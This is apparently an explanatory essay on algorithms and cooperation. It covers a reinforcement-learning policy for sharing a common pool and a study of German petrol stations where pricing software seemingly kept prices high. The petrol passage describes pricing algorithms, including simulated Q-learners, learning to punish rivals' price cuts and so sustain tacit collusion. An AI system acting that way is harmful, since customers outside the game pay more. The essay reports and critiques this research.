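Software can also take the role of the authority. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Raphael Koster and colleagues studied a game in which people receive shares of a common pool and decide how much to return. The returned amount grows and replenishes the pool, but each person can keep their whole share. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used deep reinforcement learning to find a way of dividing the pool that maximised these simulated players' total earnings.

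When Koster and colleagues tested the policy on real people, it produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the simpler rules they compared it with. The policy varied how much it gave out with the amount in the pool, and it temporarily gave less to people who returned little. These reductions resemble graduated sanctions, since a person could regain a full share by cooperating again. The researchers then used what they had learned from the policy to design a simpler rule that people could understand, and players liked it better.

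The experiment shows that a policy can learn from simulated people and still work with real ones in the same game. But the designers gave the policy full control of the pool and no interests of its own, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a selfish learner would do in that position. Before using such a policy, real users would have to agree on who controls it and what it should maximise.

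### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting

Pricing software offers evidence of how algorithms behave when real money is at stake. By 2015, a third of Amazon's largest outside sellers used it, according to a study that Bertrand and colleagues cite. Bertrand and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues as the first empirical evidence of how algorithmic pricing affects competition. That study examined German petrol stations, where pricing software that used machine learning spread after 2017.

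Assad and colleagues had detailed price records but no list of the stations that had bought the software. They inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example because their local market is changing, so the researchers relied on adoption across the station's brand, which is more likely to reflect a decision at headquarters than local conditions.

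Adopting pricing software raised profit margins only where competitors had adopted it too. Margins did not rise in two-station markets where just one station had the software, or at stations without a local competitor. This pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, since better demand prediction alone should also have raised profits at stations without a rival.

One plausible reason is that the software responds quickly to price cuts. A station that cuts its price gains customers until its rival notices. If the rival checks prices once a day, the cut may be profitable, but if software matches it within minutes, the station gains almost nothing. A station with the software can still profit by undercutting a slower rival, but when both stations have it, neither can profit this way and both can keep prices high. In terms of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the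 rounds are shorter, so each player gains less from defecting before the other responds.

Assad and colleagues could not see inside the software, so they cannot tell whether the algorithms learned to keep prices high or followed a programmed rule to match rivals' prices. In simulations, Q-learners can learn to sustain high prices by punishing price cuts, and the petrol data are consistent with that explanation. Assad and colleagues also had to infer which group each station belonged to, so some stations may be in the wrong group.

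### Who pays for cooperation

Two stations that keep prices high are cooperating with each other in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma. Their customers pay the higher prices but are not players in the game, so its payoffs do not include their losses.

Suppose petrol costs two stations 1 euro a litre. When they compete, they sell a total of 1,000 litres a day at 1.05 euros and make a combined profit of 50 euros. If they cooperate by raising the price to 1.10 euros, they sell 900 litres and make 90 euros, a gain of 40 euros. The remaining customers pay 45 euros more, and those who no longer buy the other 100 litres lose up to 5 euros of benefit. The sellers' cooperation rate has risen from 0 to 100%, but society is worse off.

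The same problem affects any measure that counts only the members of a group. Simulated coalitions and human groups can both look highly cooperative by such a measure while their members defect on outsiders. Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding up the payoffs of everyone affected, including people who make no decisions in the game. In a fishery, that includes buyers as well as fishers. Buyers may pay more for fish this year because of an agreement to catch less, but without it they may have far fewer fish to buy in ten years.
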